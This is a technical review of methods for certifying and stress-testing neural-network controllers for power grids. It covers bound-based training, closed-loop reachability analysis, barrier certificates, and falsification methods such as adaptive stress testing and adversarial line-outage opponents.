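The "voltage" network predicts the voltage at every bus. Currents and power flows then follow from a fixed formula, so a verifier can bound all of them. But the predicted voltages usually correspond to demands slightly different from the network's inputs.

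The team tested both designs on grids with 57, 118, 300 and 793 buses, with loads between 60% and 100% of nominal. For each design, they trained one network normally and another with an added penalty on its CROWN bounds. Gradient descent can lower these bounds because they are computed from the network's weights with ordinary arithmetic. The team used plain CROWN during training because it is fast, and the full alpha-beta-CROWN after training.

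The table gives the guaranteed upper bounds on the worst violations for the voltage networks, in per unit.

| Grid | Bus voltage, ordinary training | Bus voltage, trained on bounds | Line current, ordinary training | Line current, trained on bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 3.44 | 0.13 | 10.96 | 0.00 |
| 118 buses | 1.32 | 0.38 | 8.25 | 0.61 |
| 300 buses | 2.73 | 0.37 | 5.28 | 0.71 |
| 793 buses | 53.0 | 0.35 | 38.33 | 2.12 |

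The bounds on generator power fell too, from 3,820 to 4.66 pu on the largest grid. For the power networks, they fell by 45% to 89%, and the bounds on generator voltage violations fell to 0.10 pu or less.

Training on bounds clearly made the networks easier to certify, but these reductions don't show that it made them safer. A bound of 53 times the nominal voltage mostly reflects how loose the calculation is. In 5,000 test cases on the 793-bus grid, the largest voltage violation was 0.01 pu with ordinary training and 0.05 pu with training on bounds. The true worst case therefore lies between 0.01 and 53 pu for the first network and between 0.05 and 0.35 pu for the second, so it may have fallen or risen.

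The paper says that it verified all operational constraints, but it means that it computed a bound for each one, which does not by itself show that the networks satisfy them. For the voltage networks, it certified no violation only for the line currents on the 57-bus grid. It also certified the generator voltages for the 118-bus power network. The bounds allow for a voltage 0.35 pu outside its limits, which is far from acceptable.

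The remaining violations of generator limits are easier to fix than those of line limits. Giraud and colleagues point out that operators can clamp a generator's setting to its limit but do not set line flows directly. Clamping changes total generation, however, so another generator has to make up the difference.

Accuracy suffered little, measured by how close the plans came to the cheapest possible generation. The power networks' scores didn't change. The voltage networks' scores fell from 99.9% to 98.8% on the 118-bus grid and from 97.8% to 95.8% on the 300-bus grid, but rose from 97.4% to 98.8% on the largest. Training the largest voltage network took 28 hours instead of 20.

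The larger decline was in how well the predicted voltages matched the actual demand at each load. On the 793-bus grid, the match fell from 89.5% to 84.9% for active power and from 81.7% to 72.0% for reactive power. This weakens the certificates, because they apply to the voltages the network predicts. If those voltages correspond to a different pattern of demand, proving that they are within limits doesn't prove that the actual grid's voltages are.

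The power networks avoid this mismatch, but training on generator bounds did not protect the lines. On the 300-bus grid, the largest line violation in the test cases rose from 1.20 to 1.77 pu.

### The largest grids, and what is missing

The 793-bus grid is the largest with published bounds for a full set of AC limits. The neural network for its voltages has three layers of 250 neurons. Under the simpler DC equations, *Scalable Exact Verification of Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Optimal Power Flow* (2024) covers grids of up to 2,869 buses. It uses alpha-beta-CROWN to compute the tight, proven neuron bounds that a MILP needs, then runs the MILP solver for up to five hours to find the exact worst case or, failing that, an upper bound. These methods have therefore reached the bus counts of some real transmission grids.

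Faster bounds have helped much less with changes to the grid's layout. *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* (2026) predicts power flow after outages, but certifying the conditions behind its method requires solving a separate semidefinite program for each outage. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) covers many grid layouts but relies on sampling for medium-sized grids, because the computation needed for a formal proof grows with the size of the grid.

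The closest work to topology control studies switching off lines to prevent wildfires. In *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching*, Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues (2025) trained networks to choose which lines to switch off on grids with 14, 24 and 118 buses. The largest network had nearly 10 million parameters. After each choice, an optimiser adjusts the generators to keep as many customers supplied as possible. The researchers then looked for the demands and fire risks that would cause the most load to be cut off.

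On the largest network, the search took about 30 seconds. Across the 12 networks, it found cases that cut off between 1.15 and 3.6 times as much load as the worst of 100 random samples. The method is falsification, although the paper's title uses the word "verification". The search can miss worse inputs, and its simplified AC equations understate the losses, so its result is only a lower bound on the worst case. The researchers leave an upper bound to future work.

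A certificate for a topology policy would need that upper bound for every switching action the policy might take, because each action changes the power flow equations. To meet the N-1 rule, it would also have to cover every single-component outage after each action. Even then, it would cover only one decision, and a policy that acts every five minutes makes 288 a day.

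## Can the closed loop be proved to stay within limits?

Even a separate proof for each decision would not show that the closed loop stays within limits. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that a policy can be robust at every step and still break a safety limit later, as small errors compound.

The closed loop is safe if its reachable set lies within the limits. No algorithm can compute this set exactly for all nonlinear grid models, so analysts compute an over-approximation, which contains the true reachable set and may be larger. If the over-approximation stays within the limits, the closed loop does too, but if it crosses them, the result is inconclusive.

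### Carrying a set through the loop

A simulation follows one state through time. Reachability analysis follows a whole set of states, repeating four operations at each step:

1. Enclose the current states in a set with a simple shape.
2. Bound the actions that the policy can take anywhere in that set, using CROWN or another network verifier.
3. Push the states, actions and disturbances through the grid's equations, rounding outward, to get a set that contains every possible next state.
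4. Check the new set against the limits and start again from it.

The simplest shape is a box, with one interval for each quantity. A zonotope is a centre point plus several fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own coefficient, which can take any value from −1 to 1. A Taylor model is a polynomial in the starting values plus an interval that covers the polynomial's error. Unlike boxes and interval arithmetic, zonotopes and Taylor models can represent two quantities rising and falling together, which matters a great deal in a feedback loop.

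### A false alarm at step four

Suppose a grid's frequency starts within 0.1 Hz of its nominal value and must stay within 0.5 Hz of it. Let x be the deviation. At each step the policy applies a correction u = −x, and the deviation becomes x + 0.5u. Substituting −x for u gives 0.5x, so the deviation halves at every step and the loop is safe.

If the analyst bounds x and u separately, each between −0.1 and 0.1, the largest next deviation appears to be 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15. Reaching it would require a deviation of 0.1 and a correction of 0.1 at the same time, but the policy applies a correction of −0.1 when the deviation is 0.1. The same error recurs at every step, so the interval grows by a factor of 1.5 each time and passes 0.5 Hz at step 4. This is a false alarm, because the loop can never enter the states that triggered it.

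A zonotope avoids this by representing the deviation as x = 0.1β and the correction as u = −0.1β, where β is a shared coefficient. Because β is the same in both, their combination is 0.05β and the interval halves, as it should.

A real policy is a neural network, not a formula that an analyst can substitute. The same policy written with two ReLU neurons is

> u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x).

When x lies between −r and r, ReLU(x) lies between x/2 and x/2 + r/2, and ReLU(−x) lies between −x/2 and −x/2 + r/2. Subtracting shows that u is within r/2 of −x. The next deviation is therefore within r/4 of 0.5x, so its size is at most 0.75r. The table gives the largest deviation in hertz under each calculation.

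| Step | x and u bounded separately | Straight-line bounds on the network | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.150 | 0.075 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.056 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.338 | 0.042 | 0.013 |
| 4 | 0.506 | 0.032 | 0.006 |

The straight lines lose some precision, but they keep enough of the connection between x and u to prove safety. A verifier that adjusts the slopes of the lower lines can recover the exact answer here.

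### Reducing false alarms

Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, criticise earlier methods for roughly the mistake in the example, applying both extremes of control from every state. Their method keeps the straight-line relation between measurement and action, optimises over all the states in the set at once, and splits the starting set into smaller pieces. Compared with an earlier method that used semidefinite programming, it cut the excess size of the sets by a factor of five in 1/150 of the computing time. The neural network controls a simulated quadrotor and other test systems, one of them with 270 states, but none is a power grid.

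Splitting tightens interval bounds here too. If the analyst cuts the interval from −0.1 to 0.1 into four equal pieces and bounds x and u separately on each, the piece from 0.05 to 0.1 leads to deviations between 0 and 0.075. No other piece leads to a deviation larger than 0.075 in size, so the interval now shrinks instead of growing. But cutting the interval for every state of an 18-state grid model into four would give about 69 billion pieces.

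For nonlinear systems, Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023) warn in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* that joining a network verifier to a reachability toolbox can produce very loose sets. They instead build a larger system with twice as many states, which tracks a lower and an upper bound for each original state. A single simulation gives a box that contains every trajectory of the original system, and they use the time saved to split the set of starting states into smaller pieces. They test the method on neural controllers for a vehicle and a quadrotor.

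Training on bounds can also make policies easier to certify. In *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) compute CROWN bounds on the reachable sets during training and penalise large ones. In one experiment with a simple steered vehicle, two policies behaved almost identically in sampled runs, but the one trained with the heavier penalty had much tighter bounds. In another, a linear policy avoided every obstacle in the sampled runs, but its computed reachable sets overlapped one obstacle. A neural network with three small hidden layers solved the same task with bounds tight enough to prove that it missed both obstacles over 24 steps.

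### Proofs that do not expire

One further check can extend a 24-step proof indefinitely. If the set of states computed for the next step lies inside the current set, every state in the current set leads back into it, so the loop can never leave. Engineers call such a set invariant. Chaudhury and colleagues added a training penalty that favours invariance and found that the vehicle's set at step 23 lay inside its set at step 22.

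Larger disturbances require a larger invariant set. Suppose that changes in load can push the frequency in the example by up to 0.2 Hz per step in either direction. A deviation of at most r then becomes at most 0.5r + 0.2, which is no larger than r when r is at least 0.4. The interval from −0.4 to 0.4 Hz is therefore invariant, and a deviation that starts inside it stays within the limit as long as the assumptions hold. If load changes can push the frequency by up to 0.3 Hz per step, the smallest invariant interval runs from −0.6 to 0.6 Hz. Three consecutive pushes of 0.3 Hz in the same direction take the deviation from 0.1 to 0.54 Hz, which exceeds the limit, so the alarm is correct in this case.

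Another way to prove safety for all time is to find a barrier certificate, a function of the state that is at most zero on every starting state, is positive on every unsafe state, and never increases as the system moves. No trajectory from a starting state can then reach an unsafe one. For the undisturbed example, x² − 0.01 works because x² falls to a quarter of its value at each step. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Review on Set-Theoretic Methods for Safety Verification and Control of Power System*, note that this approach doesn't require computing trajectories or reachable sets explicitly, but that a search for a certificate can fail even when the system is safe.

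The calculations so far run forward from the starting states. Backward analysis begins with the unsafe states and computes which earlier states could lead to them. If none is a starting state, the loop is safe. In the undisturbed example, a deviation above 0.5 Hz requires one above 1 Hz a step earlier and above 8 Hz four steps earlier, far outside the starting interval. Backward analysis also shows which starting states an operator could safely allow, not just whether one chosen set is safe.

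Neural networks make the backward set difficult to compute. A ReLU that outputs zero could have received any negative number, so the analyst can't simply run the policy in reverse, and Everett and colleagues add that the network's weight matrices often have no inverse. For conventional models, analysts can solve an equation for the set's boundary over a grid of points covering the state space. With 100 points per state variable, a model with four variables needs 100 million points and one with 18 needs 10³⁶. Zhang and colleagues put the practical limit of this method at four continuous state variables.

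### Why grids need two kinds of equation

Vehicles and quadrotors have equations of motion that determine the next state from the current one. A grid model has to combine such equations with the power flow equations. A generator's rotor takes time to speed up or slow down, whereas voltages across the network settle almost at once. Engineers describe the two together with differential-algebraic equations:

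> dx/dt = f(x, y, u)
>
> 0 = g(x, y, u)

Here x contains slow quantities such as rotor angles and speeds, y contains the voltages and angles at the buses, and u contains control actions and uncertain inputs. The second line contains the power flow equations, which must hold at every instant. When a transmission line trips, the rotor angles and speeds change continuously, but the voltages jump.

An analyst might prefer to eliminate y and keep only ordinary differential equations. Althoff explains in *Formal and Compositional Analysis of Power Systems using Reachable Sets* that several earlier studies did this by linearising the model and ignoring the linearisation error. The reachable sets they computed could therefore miss states that the nonlinear model can reach, so they cannot serve as proofs.

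Althoff also linearises, but accounts for the error. For each short time interval, the method linearises the equations near the middle of the current set and assumes a bound on the linearisation error. It treats this error as one more disturbance, solves the linearised power flow equations for y, and moves the set forward. It then computes the largest possible error anywhere in the resulting set. If this error is within the assumed bound, the step is valid. Otherwise the bound must be increased, and if the error becomes too large, the analyst must split the set or shorten the interval.

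### Proofs for conventional grids

Althoff applied the method to standard grids with 14 and 30 buses. Conventional governors controlled the generators, and the model contained no neural network. In the main test, the power plant with the highest output disconnected for 0.03 seconds. Each generator's starting speed could vary by 0.1 radians per second (about 0.016 Hz), and its starting angle and torque could vary slightly. The analysis ran until every possible state had returned to the starting set, which proves that the grid recovers from the disconnection if it starts anywhere in that set.

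The computing time grows with the fifth power of the number of variables, so Althoff tried dividing the grid into parts. He analysed two halves of the 14-bus grid separately, but this failed because the sets grew uncontrollably after 0.27 seconds. The analysis of each half had to allow for any voltages and angles within their ranges on the connecting lines, including patterns that would excite oscillations. Those patterns don't occur in the whole grid, where the two halves move together. Analysing the halves separately ignores the dependence between them, just as the analysis in the frequency example ignored the dependence between a measurement and an action.

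The solution was to divide only the calculation of the linearisation error, which took about 90% of the time, and do the rest of the analysis on the whole grid. The resulting sets were almost as tight as before, and the 30-bus grid now took less time than the 14-bus grid had taken without the change. Simulating every corner of the 30-bus starting set would need 2¹⁸ runs of about 1.5 seconds each, or four and a half days. Althoff estimates that this is around 100 times as long as the formal analysis, which implies that the analysis took a little over an hour. Few engineers would simulate every corner, so this comparison overstates the time saved in practice.

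Althoff also tested the longest fault from which the 14-bus grid could recover. A single simulation from the middle of the starting set gave a limit of 0.323 seconds. When the fault lasted exactly that long, the computed set grew without bound after the fault cleared. Simulations from other starting points confirmed that some trajectories settled in a different steady state, which the diverging calculation could not have shown by itself.

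El-Guindy, Chen and Althoff, in *Compositional Transient Stability Analysis of Power Systems*, divided the problem further by treating each generator separately, with ranges for the voltage and angle at its bus. They recomputed these ranges from the network equations at every step. On a 9-bus grid with three generators and 41 variables, the analysis took 51 seconds instead of 20 minutes. They tested the loss and reconnection of one line and held the generators' mechanical power constant, so the result concerns the grid's own stability and not a controller. The method is faster because it includes unrealistic combinations of voltages and angles. They acknowledge that the larger sets could therefore cross an operating limit even when the grid itself would not.

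### When the neural network is the grid model

*Neuro-Reachability of Networked Microgrids* (Zhou and Zhang, 2021) uses a neural network to model part of the system, but its controllers are conventional. Zhou and Zhang study four connected microgrids, which are small local grids with their own power sources. They assume that the equations for three of them are known and that only measurements are available for the fourth. The neural network learns the fourth microgrid's dynamics from those measurements, and the analysis combines the learned model with the known equations. The controllers use either droop control, which adjusts power in proportion to a deviation, or secondary control, which also works to remove the remaining deviation.

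Each power source could vary by 20%. The computed sets closely enclosed those from a complete physical model, even during a short circuit, although the training data contained only ordinary fluctuations. The sets were narrower and settled faster under secondary control than under droop control. Replacing one source with a conventional generator or a storage unit also narrowed them. An engineer could use such comparisons to choose between controllers without a full model of every microgrid. Zhou and Zhang give no run times or number of states, so it is hard to judge how large a system the method could handle.

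The guarantee is weaker than Althoff's because the learned model is imperfect. Zhou and Zhang add an error range to its equations and choose the smallest range for which the computed sets contain the measured trajectories. This proves that the sets cover the behaviour already observed. A fault that drives the microgrid into unfamiliar conditions could produce a larger model error, and the real state could then leave the computed set. Their short-circuit tests are reassuring but don't prove that this can't happen.

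### Ruling out what no policy could do

Analysts can handle much larger grids if they ask a narrower question. Albustami, Taha and Kazma (2026), in *Beyond Binary Controllability*, ask whether any control actions within the equipment's limits could bring a grid to a chosen state in 10 seconds. They answer with a margin, which is zero if the state is reachable and otherwise equals minus the state's distance from the reachable set.

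They compute how far the controls could push the grid in a given direction, such as a weighted mix of frequencies and voltages, instead of constructing the whole set. They then search for the direction in which the target lies furthest out of reach. On a 200-bus grid with 694 variables and 98 control inputs, their most accurate method took 18 seconds on average. A faster approximation came close to the same answer in only two of five cases, where it took a third of a second. CORA, the general toolbox that El-Guindy and colleagues used, took 13.5 seconds on a 9-bus grid and failed on grids with 39 and 200 buses. Even on the 9-bus grid, which has 12 dynamic states, the sets grew to between 6,865 and 34,057 vectors.

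These margins describe what some allowed control could achieve, so they can show that a test is unfair but can't certify a particular learned policy. If no allowed control can return the grid to normal frequency in 10 seconds, a policy that fails to do so isn't at fault. Albustami and colleagues found that the margins worsened as load and renewable generation rose, so a recovery target that is reasonable when both are low may be impossible when both are high. Their results apply to a linearised model, which is accurate only near the operating point.

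The set of everything the controls could do includes whatever a learned policy does, so if the whole set stays within the limits, nobody has to analyse the neural network. In the frequency example, suppose the equipment caps corrections at 0.1 Hz. The deviation can then grow by at most 0.05 Hz per step, and it stays within 0.5 Hz for eight steps even if the policy takes the worst possible action every time. That could be enough for a policy that acts briefly before a conventional controller takes over.

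### Neural controllers on grids

None of the studies described above covers a neural network controlling a power grid. However, Everett and colleagues handled a 270-state system with a neural controller, and the linearised 39-bus model that Albustami and colleagues used has only 138 variables. A proof for a small neural frequency controller near a fixed operating point therefore looks feasible. It would not cover a large fault, after which the linearised model stops being accurate, and like every proof here it would depend on the accuracy of the grid model.

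Most verification tools in the wider field also check one decision at a time. In the survey by Marzari and colleagues, only three entries in the table of tools cover several steps. The survey compares tools on aircraft collision avoidance and standard control exercises such as balancing a pole on a cart. There is no standard benchmark for proofs over many steps, which Marzari and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of modelling dynamics, uncertainty and requirements over time.

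Marzari and colleagues name scalability as the main obstacle. Most methods also assume that the system's dynamics are known or closely approximated. If a policy has memory, its actions depend on past measurements as well as current ones, so an analyst has to bound the memory too. A simple box around the memory's possible values will include many that no real sequence of measurements could produce.

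### Switching, relays and long horizons

Governors adjust power smoothly, but a topology policy chooses among separate actions, and each action gives the grid different equations. If the policy would choose different actions for different states in the current set, the analyst has to follow one set for each action. With two possible actions at every five-minute decision, there are 4,096 branches after an hour and more than 10⁸⁶ after a day. The analyst could enclose several branches in one larger set, but that set would also contain states that no action produces.

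Protection relays add cases to the analysis beyond those the policy creates. A relay disconnects equipment when a measurement crosses a threshold, often only after a delay, so the analysis has to track both the measurement and how long it has been past the threshold. A 39-bus test grid with 46 branches has about 70 trillion combinations of connected and disconnected branches. Most will never occur, but the analysis can discard a combination only after showing that the closed loop can't reach it.

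Loose bounds make this worse. Suppose a relay in the frequency example sheds load at a deviation of 0.3 Hz. The calculation that bounds x and u separately passes this threshold at step 3, so the analyst has to follow the effects of a disconnection that would never happen. On a larger grid, those effects could include line overloads and a cascade that would never happen either. Althoff's and El-Guindy's tests avoided this difficulty because the faults began and ended at preset times, regardless of the state.

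Small errors build up over long horizons. If each step makes the computed set of reachable states 1% too wide and nothing in the loop shrinks it, the set is almost 18 times as wide as it should be after the 288 decisions in a day. An invariant set would stop the growth, but it would have to move with the forecast because demand changes through the day. Rules about timing take even more computation to check. To verify that a policy always relieves an overload within three steps, the analyst has to combine the grid model with a record of how much time is left, and Marzari and colleagues note that the combined model can be exponentially larger than the original.

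It may be easier to prove something about the safeguards around the policy than about the policy itself. Zhang and colleagues describe a supervisor for wind turbines that uses a barrier certificate to determine when the turbines must start supporting the grid's frequency. A similar supervisor could let a learned policy act freely while the grid is inside an invariant region, and hand control to a proven fallback before the grid leaves that region. The policy itself would then need no proof, as long as the supervisor reacted in time.

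Unlike Malik's one-step shield, such a supervisor could not run out of safe actions, because one always exists inside an invariant region for the fallback. But someone still has to compute that region for a real grid, and the difficulties with size and switching apply to the fallback too. If a neural network learns the barrier function, that network also needs verifying. Marzari and colleagues report that shields with such guarantees have so far worked mainly in small problems with discrete states.

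## How are failures searched for?

The proofs described so far do not cover a neural network that controls a grid over many steps. Falsification, the search for a scenario in which the safety claim fails, can test such a network at any size because it only requires running the network in a simulator.

### Turning a limit into a number to minimise

If a test reports only pass or fail, a search has nothing to follow until it happens to hit a failure. Engineers therefore define a margin, which measures how close the grid came to a limit at the worst moment of the run. For line loadings it could be

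> margin = the smallest value of (1 − loading) over all lines and all time steps.

A negative margin means an overload. Falsification is then the optimisation problem of finding the disturbances in W that minimise the margin. These disturbances include which lines trip and when, how far each load departs from its forecast, and the error in each measurement. Measurement errors don't change the grid and do harm only through the actions the policy takes in response.

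In the earlier example of a split substation, line B carries 94% of its rating at forecast demand, so the margin is 0.06. At 105% of forecast, it is 0.013. Both runs pass, but an optimiser that compares them will try higher demand, and the margin reaches zero at about 106.4% of forecast. Voltage and frequency have different units, so engineers have to scale their margins before combining them with the line-loading margin.

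### Four ways to choose the next test

| Method | How it chooses | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Draws scenarios from a distribution | A simulator that runs chosen scenarios |
| Gradient search | Changes the scenario in the direction that shrinks the margin fastest | Derivatives of the simulator and policy, or extra runs to estimate them |
| Evolutionary search | Keeps the scenarios with the smallest margins, then varies and combines them | The margin from each run |
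| Learned opponent | Picks each disturbance during the run, using a policy trained over many runs | Step-by-step control of the simulator, a reward and usually the grid's state |

Random sampling can estimate a failure rate, but it wastes most of its runs when failures are rare. If one scenario in 100,000 fails, finding a failure takes 100,000 runs on average.

Gradient search needs far fewer runs but can stop at a local minimum, where every small change makes the scenario milder even though a much worse one exists elsewhere. *Adversarial optimization leads to over-optimistic security-constrained dispatch, but sampling can help* (Dawson and Fan, 2023) illustrates this with the function x⁴ − 0.5x³ − x². A downhill search starting from a negative x stops at x = −0.544, where the function is about −0.13. The true minimum is about −0.52, at x = 0.919.

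Dawson and Fan found the same problem on grids with 14 and 57 buses. They tested a dispatch, a set of generator settings chosen once, rather than a policy that acts repeatedly. A line that is either in or out has no gradient, so they gave each line a strength that varies smoothly between the two. One optimiser adjusted the dispatch to withstand ten outage scenarios, while a gradient search adjusted the scenarios to make the dispatch fail. The final dispatch withstood all ten, but 17.7% of a million random scenarios caused a voltage or power limit violation on the 14-bus grid.

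One remedy adds random steps to the gradient search so it can leave local minima and collect more varied scenarios. With this change, none of the random scenarios was worse than the worst one the search had predicted. The new dispatch cost more to run.

Evolutionary search is less likely to get stuck because it works on many scenarios at once, but it usually fixes a whole scenario before the run begins. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) makes a related criticism, that simulated annealing and other general-purpose optimisers ignore the order of events. A learned opponent can choose its second line outage based on how the policy handled the first. However, it has to be trained, and the training can also settle on a poor strategy.

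### Adaptive stress testing

Most searches of this kind look for the worst failure. Adaptive stress testing, the method that Lee and colleagues present, looks for the most probable one. The tester is itself a reinforcement learning agent. At each step it chooses a disturbance x, the system under test responds, and the simulator moves to its next state s. The tester's reward has three cases:

- For each ordinary step, it receives log p(x | s), the logarithm of the disturbance's probability in the current state.
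- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a large bonus, R.
- If the run ends without one, it receives −d, where d measures how far the run was from failing.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among the paths that fail, the most probable one earns the most.

Suppose the failure is a blackout and the bonus is 100. On path A, a line trips (probability 0.001), nothing unusual happens for a step (0.9), and then demand jumps (0.02). On path B, the same line trips, a second line trips (0.001), and nothing unusual follows (0.9). Both paths end in a blackout. Path A has a probability of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, and the logarithms of its step probabilities add up to −10.9, for a total reward of 89.1. Path B has a probability of 9 × 10⁻⁷ and a total reward of 86.1. The tester therefore selects path A, which is 20 times as probable. Three uneventful steps have a probability of 0.729,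 but they don't cause a blackout, so they receive no bonus and their total reward is −0.3.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that the probability of the most probable failure is an upper bound on the probability of every other failure path. The bound holds only if the search found the most probable failure, and they acknowledge that the search can get stuck. The bound also applies to each path separately, not to their total probability. A thousand other blackout paths with a probability of 10⁻⁵ each would together be more than 500 times as probable as path A.

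The reward does not depend on how severe a failure is. If the definition of failure includes both brief overloads and blackouts, the tester will report whichever is more probable, which is usually the overload. Engineers who care about blackouts have to search for them separately.

Many simulators do not give access to their internal state. Lee and colleagues test with these by letting the tester choose only the seed of the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always produce the same disturbances, so the tester can return to an earlier state by replaying the seeds that led there. The tester chooses seeds using Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of seed sequences and spends more runs on branches that have scored well, while still trying branches it has rarely explored. A grid operator could use this method to test a vendor's software without seeing its internals, as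 long as the simulator outputs the probability of each step, whether a failure occurred and how close it came.

### Near-collisions in ACAS X

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that instructs pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Like a grid controller, it acts repeatedly in a closed loop. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied the prototypes as compiled software with a hidden internal state. A failure was a near-collision, defined as two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The tester chose the pilots' own manoeuvres, and a model based on radar records of US airspace gave the probability of each.

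The tester found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. Random simulation with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft encounters. The encounters began in positions likely to lead to a near-collision, and the tester then steered them towards one, so the 18% is not a failure rate.

The recorded paths show how the failures happen. In one, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond, so the aircraft told to climb started from below the other. In several three-aircraft encounters, conflicting coordination messages led ACAS X to give all three aircraft the same climb rate, so they gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew about this fault and were working on it.

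The researchers also searched for encounters in which ACAS X fails but its predecessor, TCAS, does not. They ran two simulators on the same seeds and rewarded the tester for a failure in only one of them. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed, and the reverse search found 39 on which only TCAS failed.

RTCA, a body that sets aviation standards, accepted ACAS X in September 2018. Lee and colleagues reported their findings to the development team to guide the design and assess the remaining risk, but they don't claim that the findings determined RTCA's decision. The failure rates presented to RTCA came from large sets of simulated encounters. In the largest set, which had more than 75 million encounters, the probability of a near-collision was about 17% lower with ACAS X than with TCAS. Stress testing showed how the remaining failures occur.

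### Opponents that disconnect lines

The opponent in the robustness track of the 2020 L2RPN competition was much simpler. It followed a fixed rule and did not learn (Omnes, Marot and Donnot, 2020, *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*). Once a day, at a random time, it disconnected one of ten lines for four hours. It was more likely to pick a line whose loading was high relative to that line's average. Omnes and colleagues did not try a trained opponent because it would have needed reliable and diverse policies to train against.

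They also checked whether policies that did well against this opponent were prepared for N-1. With the opponent switched off, they ran leading policies through the 24 test weeks. At every step, they simulated the loss of each of the ten lines and looked for overloads, giving the worst losses the most weight. The top-scoring policy was also the best prepared in almost every week. But two others, which scored 52.42 and 45.00 against the opponent, were hardly better prepared than a simple rule that only reconnects lines, which scored 10.76. Omnes and colleagues suggest that these two policies recover well after a loss, whereas the check measures only how ready the grid is beforehand.

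In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained an opponent whose reward was the negative of the policy's. It could disconnect one line every 50 steps, choosing from about a sixth of the lines. They excluded lines whose loss caused an immediate blackout. The policies included two L2RPN winners from 2020, KAIST and PARL. The table gives the average number of five-minute steps before a blackout, over ten scenarios of up to 864 steps (three days).

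| Opponent | KAIST, 14 buses | KAIST, 36 substations | PARL, 36 substations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 813 | 738 | 864 |
| Random | 343 | 55 | 104 |
| Random, favouring heavily loaded lines | 322 | 44 | 155 |
| Learned | 160 | 35 | 7 |

The learned opponent was the strongest in every column, and in most runs a single disconnection caused a blackout. But its advantage over random outages varied. On the larger grid, KAIST failed so quickly against random outages that a learned opponent could hardly do more damage. PARL, by contrast, lasted almost nine hours against random outages but about half an hour against the learned opponent. These tests were also harsher than the competition, because the opponent could act every 50 steps, which is more than five times a day.

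### Wrong measurements

Other testers leave the grid alone and change what the policy sees. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, tested a topology policy on the 14-bus grid in this way. They averaged their results over 35 episodes of up to 8,064 steps, or 28 days, and compared three testers:

- A random tester imitated faulty equipment. It set some readings to zero and multiplied others by a random factor, and each error lasted half an hour on average.
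- A gradient tester changed every reading by up to 10% at each step to make the policy's preferred action look less attractive. It estimated the gradient by raising and lowering one reading at a time and watching the policy's output.
- A reinforcement learning tester chose when to interfere and how, with the aim of lowering the policy's long-term reward.

With the first two testers, survival time and total reward stayed above 90% of normal in most cases. With the third, survival time, total reward and reward per action all fell below 30%. The gradient tester changed fewer than 2 actions per 1,000 steps, and the reinforcement learning tester changed 53.

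This comparison does not show that reinforcement learning is the better search method, because the third tester could also replace up to three readings with zero or a very large number, which the gradient tester could not do. The gradient tester attacked one decision at a time, while the third tester aimed for long-term damage. A fair comparison would give both testers the same permitted errors and the same goal.

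### Are the failures plausible?

Adversarial testing is often criticized for finding scenarios that would never happen, since a tester with enough freedom can defeat any policy, for instance by disconnecting every line. One remedy is to limit the tester by likelihood, as adaptive stress testing does. Dawson and Fan similarly add the logarithm of a scenario's probability to its severity. If each line has a 5% chance of being out, each additional outage lowers the log-probability by about 2.9, so it raises the total only if it adds more than that to the severity. However, the balance between likelihood and severity depends on the scale used for severity, and a large enough penalty for violated limits makes likelihood almost irrelevant.

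Likelihood limits also depend on the model that supplies the probabilities. The ACAS X search favoured probable paths, but Lee and colleagues judged many of the failures it found to be extremely rare in practice. In some, a pilot manoeuvred hard against an instruction before obeying it. In others, one aircraft suddenly accelerated towards another, which was too likely in the simulator because it left out the early traffic alerts that make pilots more careful.

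A model can also make a realistic scenario seem less likely than it is. Suppose the two lines on path B share a corridor, and a storm that trips the first has a 10% chance of tripping the second. Path B's probability is then 9 × 10⁻⁵, which is five times path A's instead of a twentieth of it. Adaptive stress testing can use probabilities that depend on the current state, but the modeler has to know about the shared corridor and include it.

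The other answer is to limit the tester to physically plausible errors. In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) trained a tester to mislead a learned controller for two wind turbines. The tester could shift the measured wind direction by at most 10 degrees and the measured wind speed by at most 4 metres per second. Each error could change by at most a tenth of its maximum every ten seconds, so it had to build up gradually. An error of 4 metres per second is still large when the actual wind speed is 6 to 7 metres per second.

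For deliberate tampering, a physical limit makes more sense than a likelihood, because an attacker does not choose at random. Tjhay and colleagues took their 10% limit from earlier work, which reported that the grid's usual data checks can't detect errors up to that size.

The engineers still have to decide which failures to fix. Lee and colleagues note that ACAS X could have prevented some of the sudden-manoeuvre cases by intervening earlier, but this would have meant more alerts in ordinary flights. A grid policy that prepares for every scenario a tester finds could also become needlessly expensive to run.

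### When a search finds nothing

The search found no near-collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters. Lee and colleagues say that either none was reachable in those encounters or the search missed it. Searches with more computing time found more near-collisions, so at least some of the shorter searches that found none had missed one.

Testing a policy against only one opponent can greatly overstate its robustness. Pan and colleagues also tested policies against opponents trained on other policies. The KAIST policy lasted 444 steps against an opponent trained on a weak baseline policy, but only 18 against one trained on KAIST itself.

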